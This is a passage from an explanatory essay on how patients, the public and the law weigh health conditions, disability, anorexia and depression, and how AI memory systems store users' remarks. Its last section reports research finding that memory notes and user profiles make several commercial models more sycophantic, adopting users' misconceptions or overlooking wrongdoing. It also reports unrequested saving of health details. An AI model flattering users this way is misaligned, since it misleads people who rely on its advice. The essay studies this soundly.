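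Not every study finds that patients give higher values than the public. In *A meta-analysis demonstrates no significant differences between patient and population preferences*, Dolders, Zeegers and colleagues (2006) found no overall gap, though Peeters suspects that counting some samples more than once distorted the result. In *Are patients' judgments of health status really different from the general population?*, Krabbe, Tromp and colleagues (2011) think measurement methods probably account for most of the reported differences.

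The gap between patients' and the public's values also varies with the disease and its severity. In *Patient and general population values for luminal and perianal fistulising Crohn's disease*, patients valued a description of severe bowel disease at 0.73 and the public valued it at 0.65, but the two groups agreed almost exactly about mild disease. In *Differences in health state valuation for small, low-risk thyroid cancer*, a 2025 study, survivors gave higher values than the public, but the paper cites another study in which patients with breast or colorectal cancer gave lower values than the public.

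The public may also misjudge which health problems matter most. Brazier, Rowen and colleagues (2017), in *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation*, describe a comparison between the public's values and those of 3,376 patients with eight different conditions. Anxiety and depression lowered the patients' ratings of their own health more than the public's values implied, while pain and poor mobility lowered them less. An assistant that adopted the public's view might give too much weight to one user's poor mobility and too little to another's low mood.

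### Whose values should count

In 1996, an influential American expert panel recommended using the public's preferences for decisions about resources, and many agencies have taken the same view. According to *Whom should we ask?* (Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues, 2020), the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England and Wales, recommended public values in its 2013 guide. The Dutch Health Care Institute also favored them (van Dongen and colleagues, 2019). In its guidelines, Sweden's Dental and Pharmaceutical Benefits Agency instead preferred values from people who have the condition.

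Helgesson and colleagues reviewed 82 articles for arguments about whether patients or the public give more accurate values for health conditions. The most common argument for asking patients is that they know what their condition is like. Members of the public get a short description and tend to focus on what has been lost. Many imagine the shock of going blind when they are asked about living with blindness for years.

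Healthy people also overlook how people adapt to disability. A cyclist who becomes paralyzed may take up wheelchair sport, get better at using the abilities they still have, or come to care about different things. None of this requires self-deception. A healthy person may also see little difference between being paralyzed on one side with speech and without it, because both seem terrible. But keeping their speech makes an enormous difference to someone living with the paralysis.

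The case for asking the public also relies on adaptation. Patients may deny how ill they are, forget what full health allows, or resign themselves to achieving less. If the patients in the muscle disease example said 0.7 only because they had given up hope, the cure would be credited with two fewer QALYs for that reason. Adaptation could count against patients even when it is admirable, since those who had worked hard to live well with a disease could lose funding to those who had not.

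One argument for using the public's standard is that taxpayers pay for public health care. That may be a good reason to give them a say in how the money is spent, but it doesn't make them good judges of life with a disease. Another argument is that patients have an interest in exaggerating their suffering to get treatment. Helgesson and colleagues reply that patients usually rate their health higher than the public does, which makes treatments that improve health look less valuable.

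They tentatively conclude that experience is the more accurate source because patients are better informed. (They disclose that one of them had previously helped produce a set of values based on patients' experience.) This is persuasive about what a condition feels like, but a value also depends on what full health would be like. Brazier and colleagues point out that someone who has been ill for many years may find full health as hard to imagine as a healthy person finds illness. The woman with period pain may well have this difficulty.

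Asking patients also leaves some of them out, because people in the worst health may be unable or unwilling to answer long questions about trading away years of life. Brazier and colleagues describe a Swedish survey of about 46,000 people in which only 0.1%, fewer than 50 people, reported the most severe level of mobility problems. If the most distressed patients don't take part, the average will make severe illness look better than it is.

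The dispute also depends on what a health state includes. If it consists only of how life feels, no outsider can correct a patient's rating. Helgesson and colleagues argue that if it includes what a person can do, outsiders may notice lost opportunities that the patient no longer misses. Nussbaum's list of central capabilities reflects a similar view.

Brazier and colleagues suggest giving members of the public better information about what patients experience before asking for their values. An assistant could do something similar for a user who has just become disabled and may still share the public's view. It could be most useful to tell them how people rate their lives after several years with the condition, provided the assistant mentions that the figures may leave out the worst-off. This is an inference, because none of this research tested an assistant.

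### Whether wellbeing recovers

The disability paradox is the difference between how disabled people describe their lives and what outsiders expect. *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life*, a study of disabled Australians, credits the idea to Albrecht and Devlieger, who asked why so many people with disabilities report a high quality of life. It also cites Koch, who doubted there was a paradox because social support, money, outlook and ways of coping could explain these reports.

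Some versions of the paradox are exaggerated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026) summarizes the evidence as showing that disabled people's self-rated wellbeing is somewhat below average, but much higher than many non-disabled people assume. *Does Happiness Adapt?* (Oswald and Powdthavee, 2007) points out that the disabled people in a famous 1978 study were significantly less satisfied with their lives than the comparison group, although the study is supposed to have found that paraplegics were as happy as everybody else.

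To see whether people recover, researchers have to follow them from before they become disabled. Oswald and Powdthavee used a British survey that asked the same people every year how satisfied they were with life, on a scale from 1 to 7. People without disabilities averaged 5.28. Those who were too disabled to work but could do everyday tasks such as dressing and climbing stairs averaged 4.69, and those who couldn't do one or more of these tasks averaged 4.05.

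Oswald and Powdthavee estimated that people recovered about half of the initial loss of wellbeing after a moderate disability and about 30% after a severe one. Someone whose satisfaction fell by one point when they became severely disabled would end up about 0.7 points below where they started.

The psychologist Richard Lucas used the same surveys and concluded that people hardly adapt. Oswald and Powdthavee think the statistical methods explain the disagreement. Their fixed-effects method uses only changes within each person's life, whereas Lucas's also uses differences between people. If people who stay disabled for longer were already less satisfied before becoming disabled, comparing them with others could hide a recovery. That is a reason to prefer the fixed-effects estimate, although Oswald and Powdthavee say they can't be certain why the results differ so much.

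We can learn little from these figures about the wheelchair user, who asks the assistant about work. Oswald and Powdthavee counted people as disabled only if they said they couldn't work, so some of the lasting loss may come from unemployment. Other research suggests people don't get used to being unemployed.

How far wellbeing recovers also depends on whether the disability lasts. Kohler and Vanhoutte followed more than 3,500 older Europeans who had begun to have difficulty with at least one basic daily activity (*Temporary Setback or Lasting Challenge?*, 2025). On average, people whose difficulty was short-lived returned to their earlier wellbeing, but those whose difficulty persisted adapted much less. Researchers who combine the two groups could therefore mistake the effects of physical recovery for psychological adaptation.

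Kohler and Vanhoutte also found that life satisfaction changed less than other measures when the difficulty began. It fell by 0.11 standard deviations, while a broader measure of quality of life fell by 0.23 and depression worsened by 0.27. An assistant that asked only whether a newly disabled user was satisfied with life could miss much of what had changed.

Poverty and mistreatment explain part of the gap in wellbeing between disabled people and others, but apparently not all of it. *The wellbeing of women and men with and without disabilities*, a study of 27 low- and middle-income countries, found that disabled people were less happy and less satisfied with life. Adjusting for differences in wealth, education, marriage, place of residence, and exposure to violence and discrimination reduced the gaps by 11% to 26%. The adjustment left out other factors that might matter, such as whether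 people could get into buildings or had a suitable wheelchair.

Even a perfectly measured average would be a poor guide to how one user is doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two hypothetical disabilities that cause the same average harm. One moderately restricts limb movement in everyone who has it. The other is harmless for 98% of the people who have it and leaves the remaining 2% completely paralyzed and in severe pain. Someone with the second disability is almost certainly better off than the average suggests, but could be far worse off.

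### Barnes and the critics

People often say that disabled people's contentment is merely adaptive, which would make it weak evidence that their lives are good. Elizabeth Barnes's reply relies on a distinction in *Precis of The Minority Body* between two views of physical disability. The bad-difference view holds that disability by itself tends to make life worse, even in a fair society. The mere-difference view, which Barnes defends, holds that disability makes someone's body unusual but doesn't by itself make their life better or worse. This view allows that disability may always do some harm, and that it may make particular people's lives worse when combined with other things.

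Barnes relies partly on disabled people who say they value being disabled. A critic may answer that these people have adapted to something bad. But on Nussbaum's account of adaptive preferences, the critic must first show that what these people adapted to is bad. The critic can't learn this from contented disabled people, having just dismissed what they said. The argument therefore assumes the claim in dispute. Barnes adds that dismissing people's word like this is usually a testimonial injustice, which means believing someone less than they deserve because of prejudice.

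Barnes also argues that the critic's reasoning would apply too widely. Someone could use it to say that happy gay people have merely adapted to the misfortune of being gay, and we would reject that at once.

Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ... " Reasoning?*, wants people to trust disabled people's testimony more but thinks these arguments prove less than Barnes believes. A critic who sees nothing bad about being gay has no reason to apply the adaptation argument to gay people. The critic may also reasonably hold a private belief about disability that they can't prove to someone who disagrees.

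This reply helps only a critic who has a reason to think a disability is bad other than finding it obvious. It also helps an assistant less than it helps a private skeptic, because if developers build in the assumption that disability is a misfortune, it can affect the advice disabled users receive.

Marsh objects more persuasively that experience supports some claims more strongly than others. If the wheelchair user says "I'm happy", we should normally believe them. "I'm no worse off than I would be if I could walk" is harder to know, because it compares their life with one they aren't living. They would be better able to judge if they had walked for 20 years first. Non-disabled people have the same difficulty when they insist that they would be miserable in a wheelchair.

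Disabled people also disagree with each other. Marsh quotes Ellen Painter Dollar, who writes about a disorder that makes bones break easily. Dollar values the wisdom and compassion that can come from living with it but says the disorder itself is not good. According to the title of the piece, she hates her disability but not her life. Her testimony suggests an assistant shouldn't infer what someone thinks of their condition from how they rate their life.

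Marsh's case for trust begins with the fact that everybody adapts. Non-disabled people also get used to disappointment, illness and the loss of people they love, so anyone who distrusts a disabled person's contentment because it comes from adaptation should distrust their own. Wrongly disbelieving people about their own lives can also hurt and disrespect them.

Mitchell (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences, Adapted Preferences*, similarly concludes that health policymakers should not discount patients' preferences. Mitchell argues that none of the main accounts of adaptive preferences shows that patients' adapted preferences are irrational, and that much of patients' adaptation comes from the ordinary human ability to respond to changed surroundings.

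Believing what the wheelchair user says about their life doesn't settle what others should provide. Begon (2020) argues in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice* that a preference can be rational and still be a poor guide to what someone is owed. For example, a building owner can't justify refusing to install a ramp by saying that the wheelchair user is already happy.

### Content with life, but not with the wheelchair

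The wheelchair user has told the assistant that they are content and don't want it to bring up cures. They have not said that their chair fits, that they can get into their dentist's office, or that their shoulders don't hurt.

Health questionnaires can miss these problems too. Brazier and colleagues quote a patient with a spinal cord injury who, when asked about walking, "just kind of took it as wheeling". That answer is sensible if the question is really about getting around. But someone who reports no problems on this basis may still have a wheelchair too heavy to lift into a car.

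*Defining health-related quality of life for young wheelchair users* (Bray, Noyes and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with 11 young wheelchair users and 24 parents in England and Wales. Participants described quality of life in terms of taking part in activities, feeling fulfilled and valuing themselves, as well as health and physical functioning. Bray and colleagues conclude that general health questionnaires are not sensitive enough for this group. They also cite earlier research suggesting that independent mobility can increase independence and reduce pain and deformity in children with impaired mobility.

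The public's standard may therefore underrate both how good the wheelchair user finds their life and how much a better chair would improve it. Helgesson and colleagues quote a warning that the public may be insensitive to small gains in mobility that severely disabled people value highly. An assistant that followed the public's view might keep suggesting a cure the user doesn't want while overlooking a cushion that would let them sit comfortably through a film.

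It would be just as mistaken to assume that a contented user has no interest in anything to do with disability. If they ask for help planning a trip, the assistant should check for step-free routes and find out how the airline handles wheelchairs, because the trip may fail otherwise. If they mention that their shoulders ache after a day of pushing their chair, the assistant can suggest pain relief or having someone check the chair's fit without implying that their life is going badly.

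Pain deserves particular attention because, as Begon noted about chronic pain, better buildings and kinder attitudes don't remove it. The user may have stopped mentioning their sore shoulders because they assume everyone who uses a wheelchair has them. That would be symptom normalization, and it could happen even to someone who is right about how well their life is going.

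## Illnesses that change what a person wants

Some illnesses may change what people want, not only what they believe about their symptoms or how they rate their lives. Someone with anorexia nervosa, an eating disorder in which people starve themselves, may know that they could die and still care more about being thin. A severely depressed person may refuse treatment that they would accept after recovering. The user who wants to abandon a treatment during a depressive episode may be in a similar position. Better information may not change such wishes, so doctors and courts ask whether the person can make the decision at all.

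### The legal test

In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires people to assume that a person has decision-making capacity until someone establishes that they don't. Others must take all practicable steps to help the person decide before concluding that they lack capacity, and can't draw that conclusion merely because the decision is unwise.

Under the Act, a person is unable to make a decision if they can't understand, retain, or use or weigh the relevant information, or can't communicate a choice. The relevant information includes the foreseeable consequences of deciding either way, or of not deciding. The standard is fairly low, since someone who can follow an explanation in simple language counts as understanding the information, and remembering it for a short time can be enough.

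Coventry City Council's *Mental Capacity Act 2005* explains that a person's inability to decide must come from the way their mind or brain is working, and that it concerns "a particular decision at a particular time". A depressed user might be able to decide where to live but not, this week, whether to stop treatment. By January, they might be able to make that decision too. The Act rules out inferring incapacity from their diagnosis alone.

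A person's refusal generally stands if they have capacity. If they lack it, others must act in their best interests and consider less restrictive options first. The outcome can therefore depend on whether someone who can repeat the facts perfectly can also weigh them.

### Anorexia and the value of being thin

Jacinta Tan and colleagues at Oxford interviewed ten patients with anorexia, aged 13 to 21, to explore this problem. They also gave them the MacCAT-T, a structured interview that many psychiatrists regard as the best test of capacity to consent to treatment. It assesses understanding, reasoning, expressing a choice, and appreciation, which means recognizing that the facts apply to oneself.

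In *But I Don't Feel It*, a commentary on the study, Vollmann (2006) writes that anorexia could affect patients' concentration, beliefs and thinking without stopping them from doing well on the test. The patients also said their values and sense of identity had changed. Grisso and Appelbaum (2006), in *Appreciating Anorexia*, note that some patients knew they might die but preferred death to losing their identity or feeling disgusting. Tan's team pointed out that the usual criteria for capacity missed these beliefs.

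A larger study, *Attitudes of patients with anorexia nervosa to compulsory treatment and coercion* (Tan, Stewart and colleagues, 2010), found the same kinds of difficulty in interviews with 29 young women from four treatment centers in southern England. Many of the women thought anorexia can make people less able to decide about treatment. They mentioned changed values, struggles over control, trouble thinking about risk, and a feeling that the disorder was part of who they were.

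All 29 participants thought that doctors should treat a person with anorexia against her will if her life depended on it. Many had resisted treatment themselves and were later grateful for it. Most did not want legal compulsion when life was not at risk, because they thought recovery needed some cooperation from the patient. They cared less about how much choice they had than about whether they trusted the people treating them. Those who felt coerced often described professionals who belittled or ignored them.

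These patients' gratitude is some evidence that their refusals did not reflect what they cared about most. But 26 of the 29 were receiving treatment when they took part, so the study included few people who had rejected it for good. Some participants may also have learned in treatment to blame their earlier refusals on the disorder.

Not all patients with anorexia lack capacity. *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance* cites a study of 70 adult women by Elzakkers and colleagues, in which clinicians judged that 46 had full capacity and 24 had diminished capacity. The MacCAT-T put 25 in the diminished group, which suggests that it doesn't always miss diminished capacity, but the totals don't show whether both methods identified the same women. Doctors also disagree about whether patients with anorexia can make appropriate decisions.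 Takimoto (2022) surveyed 223 physicians for *Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa*, and 23% of those in Japan, 32% in the UK and 35% in the US said that these patients lack the capacity to do so.

Adding a rule that an extreme preference for thinness shows incapacity would make clinicians decide which values are correct. *The ability to value* argues that this violates value neutrality. Former patients and other critics have also complained of circular reasoning, in which an assessor presumes incapacity because the patient has anorexia (*A lived experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa*).

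English judges have relied instead on whether a person can weigh information. *Anorexia, Capacity, and Best Interests* describes a case in which the judge found that a woman's need not to gain weight "overpowers all other thoughts", so she couldn't weigh the advantages of eating in any meaningful way. With this test, judges don't have to say that thinness is worthless. But a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a life-saving blood transfusion also lets one value outweigh everything else, and doctors respect that refusal.

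The difference may be that many people with anorexia are deeply divided. *Agency, ambivalence and authenticity* (Hope, Tan and colleagues, 2013) describes inner conflicts that make patients' preferences and beliefs unstable. A patient may badly want both to be thin and to live. Others can point to that conflict without ranking the two wishes for her. This helps less with a patient who feels no conflict.

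Comparing the patient with her earlier self might help, but someone who becomes ill at 14 may have no adult views from before the illness. Half of the women in Tan and colleagues' larger study were 17 or younger. If a patient began using an assistant only after she became ill, its records could show a steady wish to lose weight over several years, but that consistency would not show that the wish was independent of the disorder.

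### Whether treating depression changes what people want

Depression allows a more direct test, because researchers can ask patients before and after treatment what they want. Ganzini, Lee and colleagues' *The effect of depression treatment on elderly patients' preferences* (1994) followed 43 patients in a psychiatric unit. Interviewers asked them on admission and at discharge which life-sustaining treatments they would want in their current health and in two imagined illnesses.

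Of the 43 patients, 24 were in remission at discharge, and most of those 24 did not want more treatment than before. But 11 of the 43 (26%) wanted clearly more. These 11 had been more severely depressed and more hopeless at the start, and more likely to overestimate the risks of treatment and underestimate its benefits.

Lee and Ganzini (1994) included people without depression in a companion study, *The effect of recovery from depression on preferences for life-sustaining therapy*. They interviewed older veterans in medical wards and saw 34 depressed and 40 non-depressed patients again within six months. On average, preferences did not change significantly, whether or not the depression had lifted. But the depressed patients' choices were less stable, except on cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR).

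Later studies found larger effects. *Major depression and refusal of life-sustaining medical treatment in the elderly* (Hooper, Vaughan and colleagues, 1996) followed 22 patients in Sydney, most of them moderately depressed. Among the 18 whose depression eased, the average number of treatments they wanted rose from 6.4 to 9.6 out of 14. The increase was clearest when patients imagined an illness with a good chance of recovery.

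The studies differed in several ways that could explain the conflict. Ganzini and colleagues' patients were mostly men, while those in Sydney were mostly women. The Sydney team waited 88 days on average before asking again, while Ganzini and colleagues waited about 25, and wishes may take longer to recover than mood. Ganzini and colleagues also counted only increases of at least three treatments, so they would have missed smaller changes.

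*Views of elderly patients on cardiopulmonary resuscitation before and after treatment* (Eggar, Spencer and colleagues, 2002) reports that 17 of 49 depressed patients initially declined CPR, and 16 of those 17 accepted it after treatment. The other 32 accepted CPR both before and after treatment, whereas random fluctuation would probably have changed some of their answers too.

Depression doesn't lead everyone to refuse treatment, though. MDedge describes a study of more than 2,500 chronically ill older patients in which the depressed patients wanted more treatment than the others.

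These results suggest that a mildly depressed person who refuses treatment will probably still refuse it once the depression lifts, but a severely depressed and hopeless person may well change their mind. The evidence on moderate depression is divided. The before-and-after studies are small and decades old, and they mainly measured choices about imagined emergencies. None measured whether patients wanted to abandon a treatment they had chosen earlier, as the depressed user does. If the user's treatment is for depression, stopping it could also prolong the state of mind behind the wish to stop.

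### Dworkin and Dresser on earlier wishes

If illness has changed what someone wants, their earlier wishes are an obvious alternative guide. Philosophers have argued most about this in cases of dementia, where a person may have left instructions years before.

In *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (Dworkin, 1986), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argues that we let people make decisions that seem bad for them because autonomy lets them shape their lives by their own values. People who plan for their own dementia are using this autonomy, so their instructions keep their authority. Dworkin calls this precedent autonomy. He rejects the explanation that we defer to people because they usually know their own interests best, since we also let them do things they themselves think are bad for them, such as smoking. That explanation would also give little reason to follow old instructions, because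 people are poor judges of situations they have never been in.

Dworkin's main example is a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a refusal of blood transfusions and then, close to death, begs for one. If he is in his right mind, he has changed his decision and should get the blood. But suppose an accident has left him temporarily deranged, and he would be appalled after recovering to learn that he had received it. Dworkin thinks a transfusion would then violate his autonomy, because he is in no condition to overturn his earlier decision.

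By the same reasoning, if a person refused life-prolonging care before developing dementia and now pleads for it, respecting their autonomy requires doctors to deny it. Dworkin accepts this harsh consequence, but allows that there may be other reasons, such as humanity, to give the care anyway.

The law professor Rebecca Dresser disagrees. Her *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) argues that others should sometimes disregard patients' instructions to hasten their death when the patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. Her *Advance Care Planning* gives three reasons for limiting such instructions: people often write them without enough information, people predict badly what life with dementia will be like, and following the instructions may harm the person who now has the disease.

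The studies of disability support the point about prediction, since healthy people often expect life with an impairment to be worse than people who have it say it is. The point about harm applies even if nobody is mistaken. *Toward a Humane Death with Dementia* discusses a proposal to let people refuse, in advance, ordinary food and water in severe dementia. Even a well-informed refusal would leave a frail patient hungry and unable to understand why.

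People often recover from depression, unlike progressive dementia. A depressed user may later be able to say which decision they stand by, as the deranged Jehovah's Witness in Dworkin's example could, and that makes their earlier view more useful. But Dworkin gives earlier decisions priority only when someone has lost the general ability to direct their life by coherent values. Many depressed people still have that ability, and for them Dworkin's argument favors the present wish, because they are entitled to change their minds.

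### Instructions for a future episode

People with recurring mental illness can prepare for this conflict by writing down, while well, how they want others to treat them in a crisis. The Mental Health Act 2025 formally recognizes such instructions in England and Wales. It became law on December 18, 2025, according to the Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Mental Health Bill (England and Wales) receives Royal Assent* (2026).

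The Act defines an advance choice document as a written statement of a person's decisions, wishes or feelings about psychiatric admission, detention or inpatient treatment. The person must have capacity when they make it, and it covers a future time when they don't. Health bodies must arrange information and help for people who want to write one. They must also consider the particular benefits of writing one within a year of leaving hospital, when the person presumably remembers well what helped and what did not.

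Patients may have to wait for much of this, because NHS Providers expects the government to phase in the Act over eight to ten years (*The Mental Health Act 2025*, 2026).

The depressed user's saved conversation is a much weaker record. They explained why they chose a treatment, but may never have considered what should happen if they later wanted to stop. Dworkin requires that the person actually made a past decision with their present circumstances in mind, and it isn't enough that a choice would fit their character. "I chose this because it helped my sister" doesn't meet that requirement. "If I get depressed and say it's pointless, remind me why I started" comes much closer, but the user is asking only for a reminder.

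### The person's own view when well

An assistant can compare a person's current preferences with their usual ones or with those of most people. If it has saved conversations from when the person was well, it can also compare them with what the person valued then. This is useful after years of illness, when the person's usual preferences may reflect only the illness, and it doesn't require the assistant to rely on anyone else's idea of a good life.

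Clinicians already use this standard. Santa Clara University's *The Case of the Depressed Patient* advises doctors and relatives to consider whether a depressed patient's refusal fits the patient's past choices and values. Doctors and relatives often have to rely on memory, but an assistant may have a dated record of the person's own words.

But these words can go out of date. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies covering 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences. An earlier review, *Stability of end-of-life preferences*, found that more than 70% of preferences were stable in 17 of its 24 studies. The results differ partly because Murali and colleagues counted any change at any point. Among the higher-quality studies, each additional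 interview was associated with an increase of about 7 percentage points in the share of patients who changed. A record of one conversation can't show how often the person would have answered differently.

People also change their minds for good reasons. Suppose the depressed user wrote in April that they had chosen a medication because it had got them back to work the year before. In November they write, "It has never done anything for me." The April message is evidence against that belief, and reading it may help them weigh the decision. If they instead write, "I can't live with the nausea any more", they have learned something about the treatment since April, so the April message is a poor reason to doubt them.

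The earlier and present wishes may also conflict less than they seem to. *Supported Decision Making in the Prevention of Compulsory Interventions* discusses severely depressed patients who want to leave hospital although they previously wanted to stay alive and well. Some may agree to treatment at home from a crisis team. Likewise, the depressed user may want to stop traveling to a clinic every week more than they want to stop treatment.

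An assistant can't determine whether the user has capacity. It may notice that they sound hopeless, which predicted a change of mind in Ganzini and colleagues' study, but a psychiatrist interviewed each patient in that study. An assistant usually has only what the user types. It may not know whether they slept last night, have stopped eating, or could explain the decision in person. It also can't reliably tell which old messages the user wrote while well, because people can be depressed for months before anyone diagnoses it.

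The legal presumption of capacity is a sensible starting point for an assistant too. On that presumption, the assistant may show the user what they wrote in April but has no authority to enforce it. Serious doubt about the user's capacity is a reason to involve a clinician who can assess it. This is an inference from medicine and law, because Parliament did not write the Act with assistants in mind and none of these studies tested one.

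The assistant also has to decide what to save from November. Ganzini et al. and Hooper et al. advise severely depressed patients to postpone writing advance instructions until after treatment. By the same reasoning, an assistant should not save a refusal made during a depressive episode as a standing preference. If it did, sixteen of the patients in Eggar et al. would have had "does not want CPR" on file after they had changed their minds.

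## How memory and user profiles carry hardship into advice

An assistant can save mistaken beliefs as well as passing wishes. Suppose the woman with period pain mentions, while planning her work trip, that two days in bed each month is normal for her. A year later, she asks the assistant whether to take a job with twelve-hour shifts. She may have forgotten the remark, but a saved version can still affect the answer.

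### From a remark to a saved fact

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, describe three main parts of a memory system. An extraction step turns a conversation into short snippets of text. A retrieval step later picks out the snippets that seem relevant to a new request, and a formatting step adds them to the material the model receives. The woman's remark might pass through such a system like this (the wording is invented):

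1. She says that it is always like this and that it is normal for her. The assistant replies that pain this severe is a reason to see a doctor, and she says she might go after the trip.
2. The extraction step reduces the conversation to one note: "User spends two days a month in bed with period pain, which is normal."
3. The system stores the note without a date or any sign of who made the judgment.
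4. When she asks about the job, the retrieval step finds the note because it bears on whether she can work long shifts.
5. The model receives the note with her question and suggests that she negotiate two days off each month.

When the system extracts a note from the conversation, "she says it is normal" becomes "it is normal". The note leaves out the words "for her", the assistant's reply and her half-promise to see a doctor. A more careful note ("says this is normal for her") would record the claim as her belief. The model might still treat the matter as settled when it uses that note, particularly if years of similar notes make two days in bed look like her healthy baseline.

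She would probably not have asked the assistant to save any of this. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries from 80 users, mostly in the United States and Europe, who had donated copies of their own data. The researchers searched the message just before each entry for words such as "remember", "store" or "save". They found such a request for only 84 entries (4%), so ChatGPT had apparently saved the other 96% without being asked. The search could have missed requests worded differently, such as "from now on, call me Sam", but it would have had to miss a great many for most of the entries to have been requested.

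A larger study, *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026), found almost the same proportion in poorer countries. Of 7,051 entries from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, users had asked for 4.6%. The search covered several languages and allowed for misspellings.

At the time of the first study, OpenAI said in its documentation that it trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asked. Dash and colleagues nevertheless found health information in the memories of 35% of participants. The exact figure is uncertain because the language model they used to label the entries agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time on average.

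### How faithful the notes are

Most of the memories in the first study stayed close to what people had written. Dash and colleagues used a language model to compare each memory with the user's history. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported, and 4% as unsupported, although some of the unsupported memories came from uploaded files that the model wasn't given.

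This is reassuring about invented memories, but it doesn't help much with memories that record lowered expectations. The researchers checked whether memories matched what users said, and a note that the woman's pain is normal would pass because it matches what she said. They also included earlier memories in the history they checked against, so one mistaken note could make a later one look well supported.

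Smaller inferences matter too. When one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT saved the claim that the user likes Nirvana, which is harmless and probably true. But a similar inference would turn the student's search for the cheapest nearby college into "wants to study close to home", when the student may only have been checking what the family could afford.

ChatGPT tends to save desires, which makes this more likely. About half of the entries described something in the user's mind, such as a feeling, belief or intention, and 73% of those included a desire. Only 14% included an emotion. Dash and colleagues think this reflects OpenAI's policy of keeping lasting details and leaving out short-lived ones. But a desire can be short-lived too. If the depressed user writes that they are miserable and want to stop treatment, a system like this might save the wish and leave out the misery that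 explains it.

Some notes do keep the explanation. According to one entry, a user relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because they had limited access to doctors and lacked money.

Zaman and Hoque give examples of temporary problems that became lasting descriptions of the user. In one memory, the user "experiences a persistent dry cough", and in another, the user's electricity had twice been cut off over unpaid bills. The researchers replaced identifying details in these examples, and they did not count how often temporary problems were recorded this way. They classified only 125 of the 7,051 entries as mainly about symptoms, so a note like the woman's would be unusual, at least in this sample.

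Both studies cover ChatGPT's older saved memories. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Dreaming* announced a replacement that works in the background, combining information from many conversations and revising it over time. For example, a note that the user is going to Singapore in July later says that the user went there. Users can read a summary of what the system has learned, correct it, and say which topics the assistant should raise or avoid.

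The revisions should help with the cough, which will end, but are less likely to help with the woman's pain, which comes back every month, so the note about it never looks out of date. OpenAI describes testing whether the assistant's memory recalls useful facts, follows preferences, and keeps up with the passage of time. An assistant could pass all three tests while planning her life around untreated pain. Zaman and Hoque also believe that users' data exports no longer include the memory entries, which would make the new system harder for outsiders to study.

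### When the correction gets lost

The conversation about the work trip contained the woman's belief and the assistant's correction. If the assistant keeps only the belief, it may later give worse advice than it would with the whole conversation or with no history. Bensal and colleagues tested this with a benchmark called MIST.

The researchers began with 398 questions about science and medicine and 200 moral dilemmas on which most people agree. For each one, a language model invented a misconception that would lead a user to a particular wrong answer. Two language models then played a user and an assistant in a conversation where the user voiced the misconception. Finally, the researchers gave the model they were testing the original question alone, with the full conversation, or with notes that one of three commercial memory systems (Mem0, MemOS and Zep) had extracted from the conversation.

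Their measure of sycophancy uses only the questions that the model answers correctly without any background:

sycophancy rate = answers that switch to the user's wrong option ÷ answers that were correct without background

If a model gets 100 questions right by itself and then adopts the user's mistake on 40 of them, its rate is 40%. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

| Background given to GPT-5.2 | Science and medicine | Moral dilemmas |
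|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

(The first row is above zero because a model sometimes changes its answer when asked the same question again.)

The full conversation contained everything in the notes, yet it led to far less sycophancy. Bensal and colleagues found that all five models they tested became more sycophantic with memory. The rate for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 rose from 1.6% with the conversation to 40.2% with Mem0's notes. They conclude that extraction is the main cause, because it keeps the user's misconception and discards the context that would correct it. Mem0's notes on the moral dilemmas averaged only 47 tokens, or a few dozen words.

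The researchers also varied how the simulated people behaved. When the assistant criticized the user's mistake instead of supporting it, the rate on moral dilemmas fell from 24.8% to 15.7% with Zep but barely changed with Mem0 (43.7% to 42.1%). When the user accepted the criticism, the rate with Mem0 fell to 6.9%. Mem0 apparently recorded the user's conclusions but very little of what the assistant said.

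This suggests that a good answer in the first conversation may not protect the woman later. The notes may include the correction if she says, "You're right, I'll book an appointment", but they may include only her belief if she changes the subject, as people often do.

The effect on science and medicine questions was much smaller for GPT-5.2. If she asked directly whether pain that keeps someone in bed deserves medical attention, a similar model would probably answer correctly whatever its notes contained. But she asked about a job, so the model has to judge whether to bring up her pain at all, which has no single correct answer. Models may be easier to sway on such judgments, as they were on the moral dilemmas. This is an inference, since MIST contains no questions of that kind.

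Memory could also improve advice. When the simulated user held a correct belief, notes from the three systems led models to correct 72% to 87% of their initial mistakes on moral dilemmas. If the woman's notes included her doctor's advice to have a scan, they could improve the assistant's advice just as much.

### What a profile adds

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations, unlike the artificial ones in MIST. For two weeks, 38 American college students brought their everyday questions to a chatbot set up by the researchers, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models for personal advice, with and without each student's history, and measured how often the models failed to point out any wrongdoing by the person asking.

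A memory profile built from the history increased this kind of agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout showed no significant change with a profile, but its agreement rose by 25% with the students' actual conversations. GPT 5.1 did not change significantly with either. The study included only a few students, all at college, so it is weak evidence about people who are poor or seriously ill. But the effect occurred with real users as well as invented ones, and at least one model largely avoided it.

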